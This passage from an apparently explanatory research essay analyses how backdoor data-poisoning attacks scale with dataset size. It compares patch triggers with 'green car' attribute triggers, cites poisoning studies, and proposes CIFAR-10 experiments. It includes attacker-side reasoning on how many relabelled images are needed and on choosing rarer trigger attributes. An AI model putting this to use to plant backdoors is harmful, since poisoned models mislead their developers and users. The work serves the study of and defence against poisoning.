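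Nobody has measured m₀ or α* for green cars. Purely for illustration, suppose that m₀ is 30 and α* is 1.

| Trigger | 50,000 training images | 5 million training images |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 30 (0.06%) | 30 (0.0006%) |
| Green cars, added with false labels | 60 (0.12%) | 3,030 (0.06%) |

The number of images an attacker must relabel also grows in proportion to the dataset, because a dataset 100 times as large has 100 times as many green cars.

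The image experiments are broadly consistent with this account. Carlini and Terzis's patch worked about equally well in small and large datasets with 300 poisoned pairs but not with 75, so even a patch may need somewhat more than the minimum. The 2% that Shan and colleagues found for image generators is a ratio to the group's size, like the second term, but with α* far below 1. An attacker who uses plain photographs, without specially altered pixels, should expect to need more.

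Dao and colleagues' accessories are an intermediate case, because adding more people to the dataset badly weakened only two of the five attacks. Some of the added people may have worn similar accessories, but the researchers didn't test whether this explains the difference.

Absolute counts don't transfer well from text to images either. Image classifiers usually train on the same pictures many times, so 35 green cars seen in 100 passes give the network 3,500 exposures to the false label. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their models in a single pass. They also found that putting more poisoned samples in each batch raised the total number required, and suggested that the attack's success depends on the number of successive training steps that include some poison. If that is right, a few photographs that recur throughout training could have a larger effect than their number suggests.

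Two theories give different answers about whether more clean data makes poisoning harder, because they assume different learners. Manoj and Blum assume a learner that fits all its training data, poison included, and in their formula the clean data make no difference. The Lethal Dose Conjecture assumes the best possible defence, and under it the tolerable amount of poison grows in proportion to the dataset size, N. Wang, Levine and Feizi also cite an earlier result by Gao and colleagues, which suggests that learners can be defended whenever the poison grows more slowly than the dataset. Extra clean data can help a developer who uses it to outvote the poison, but may not help one who trains in the ordinary way on data that never contradict the trigger.

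As the dataset grows, an attacker can also keep wN small by choosing a rarer attribute, such as green cars with white roofs. The backdoor would then affect fewer cars. It might also be harder to plant, as backdoors were for CelebA's five-attribute groups.

Two simple experiments on CIFAR-10 would help to settle this. The first would keep 60 falsely labelled green cars and 30 correctly labelled ones while changing the number of other images. The second would keep the total number of images fixed and change only the number of correctly labelled green cars. If attack success fell in the first experiment, the poisoned share of the training set would matter in its own right. If it fell only in the second, α would be the number to report.
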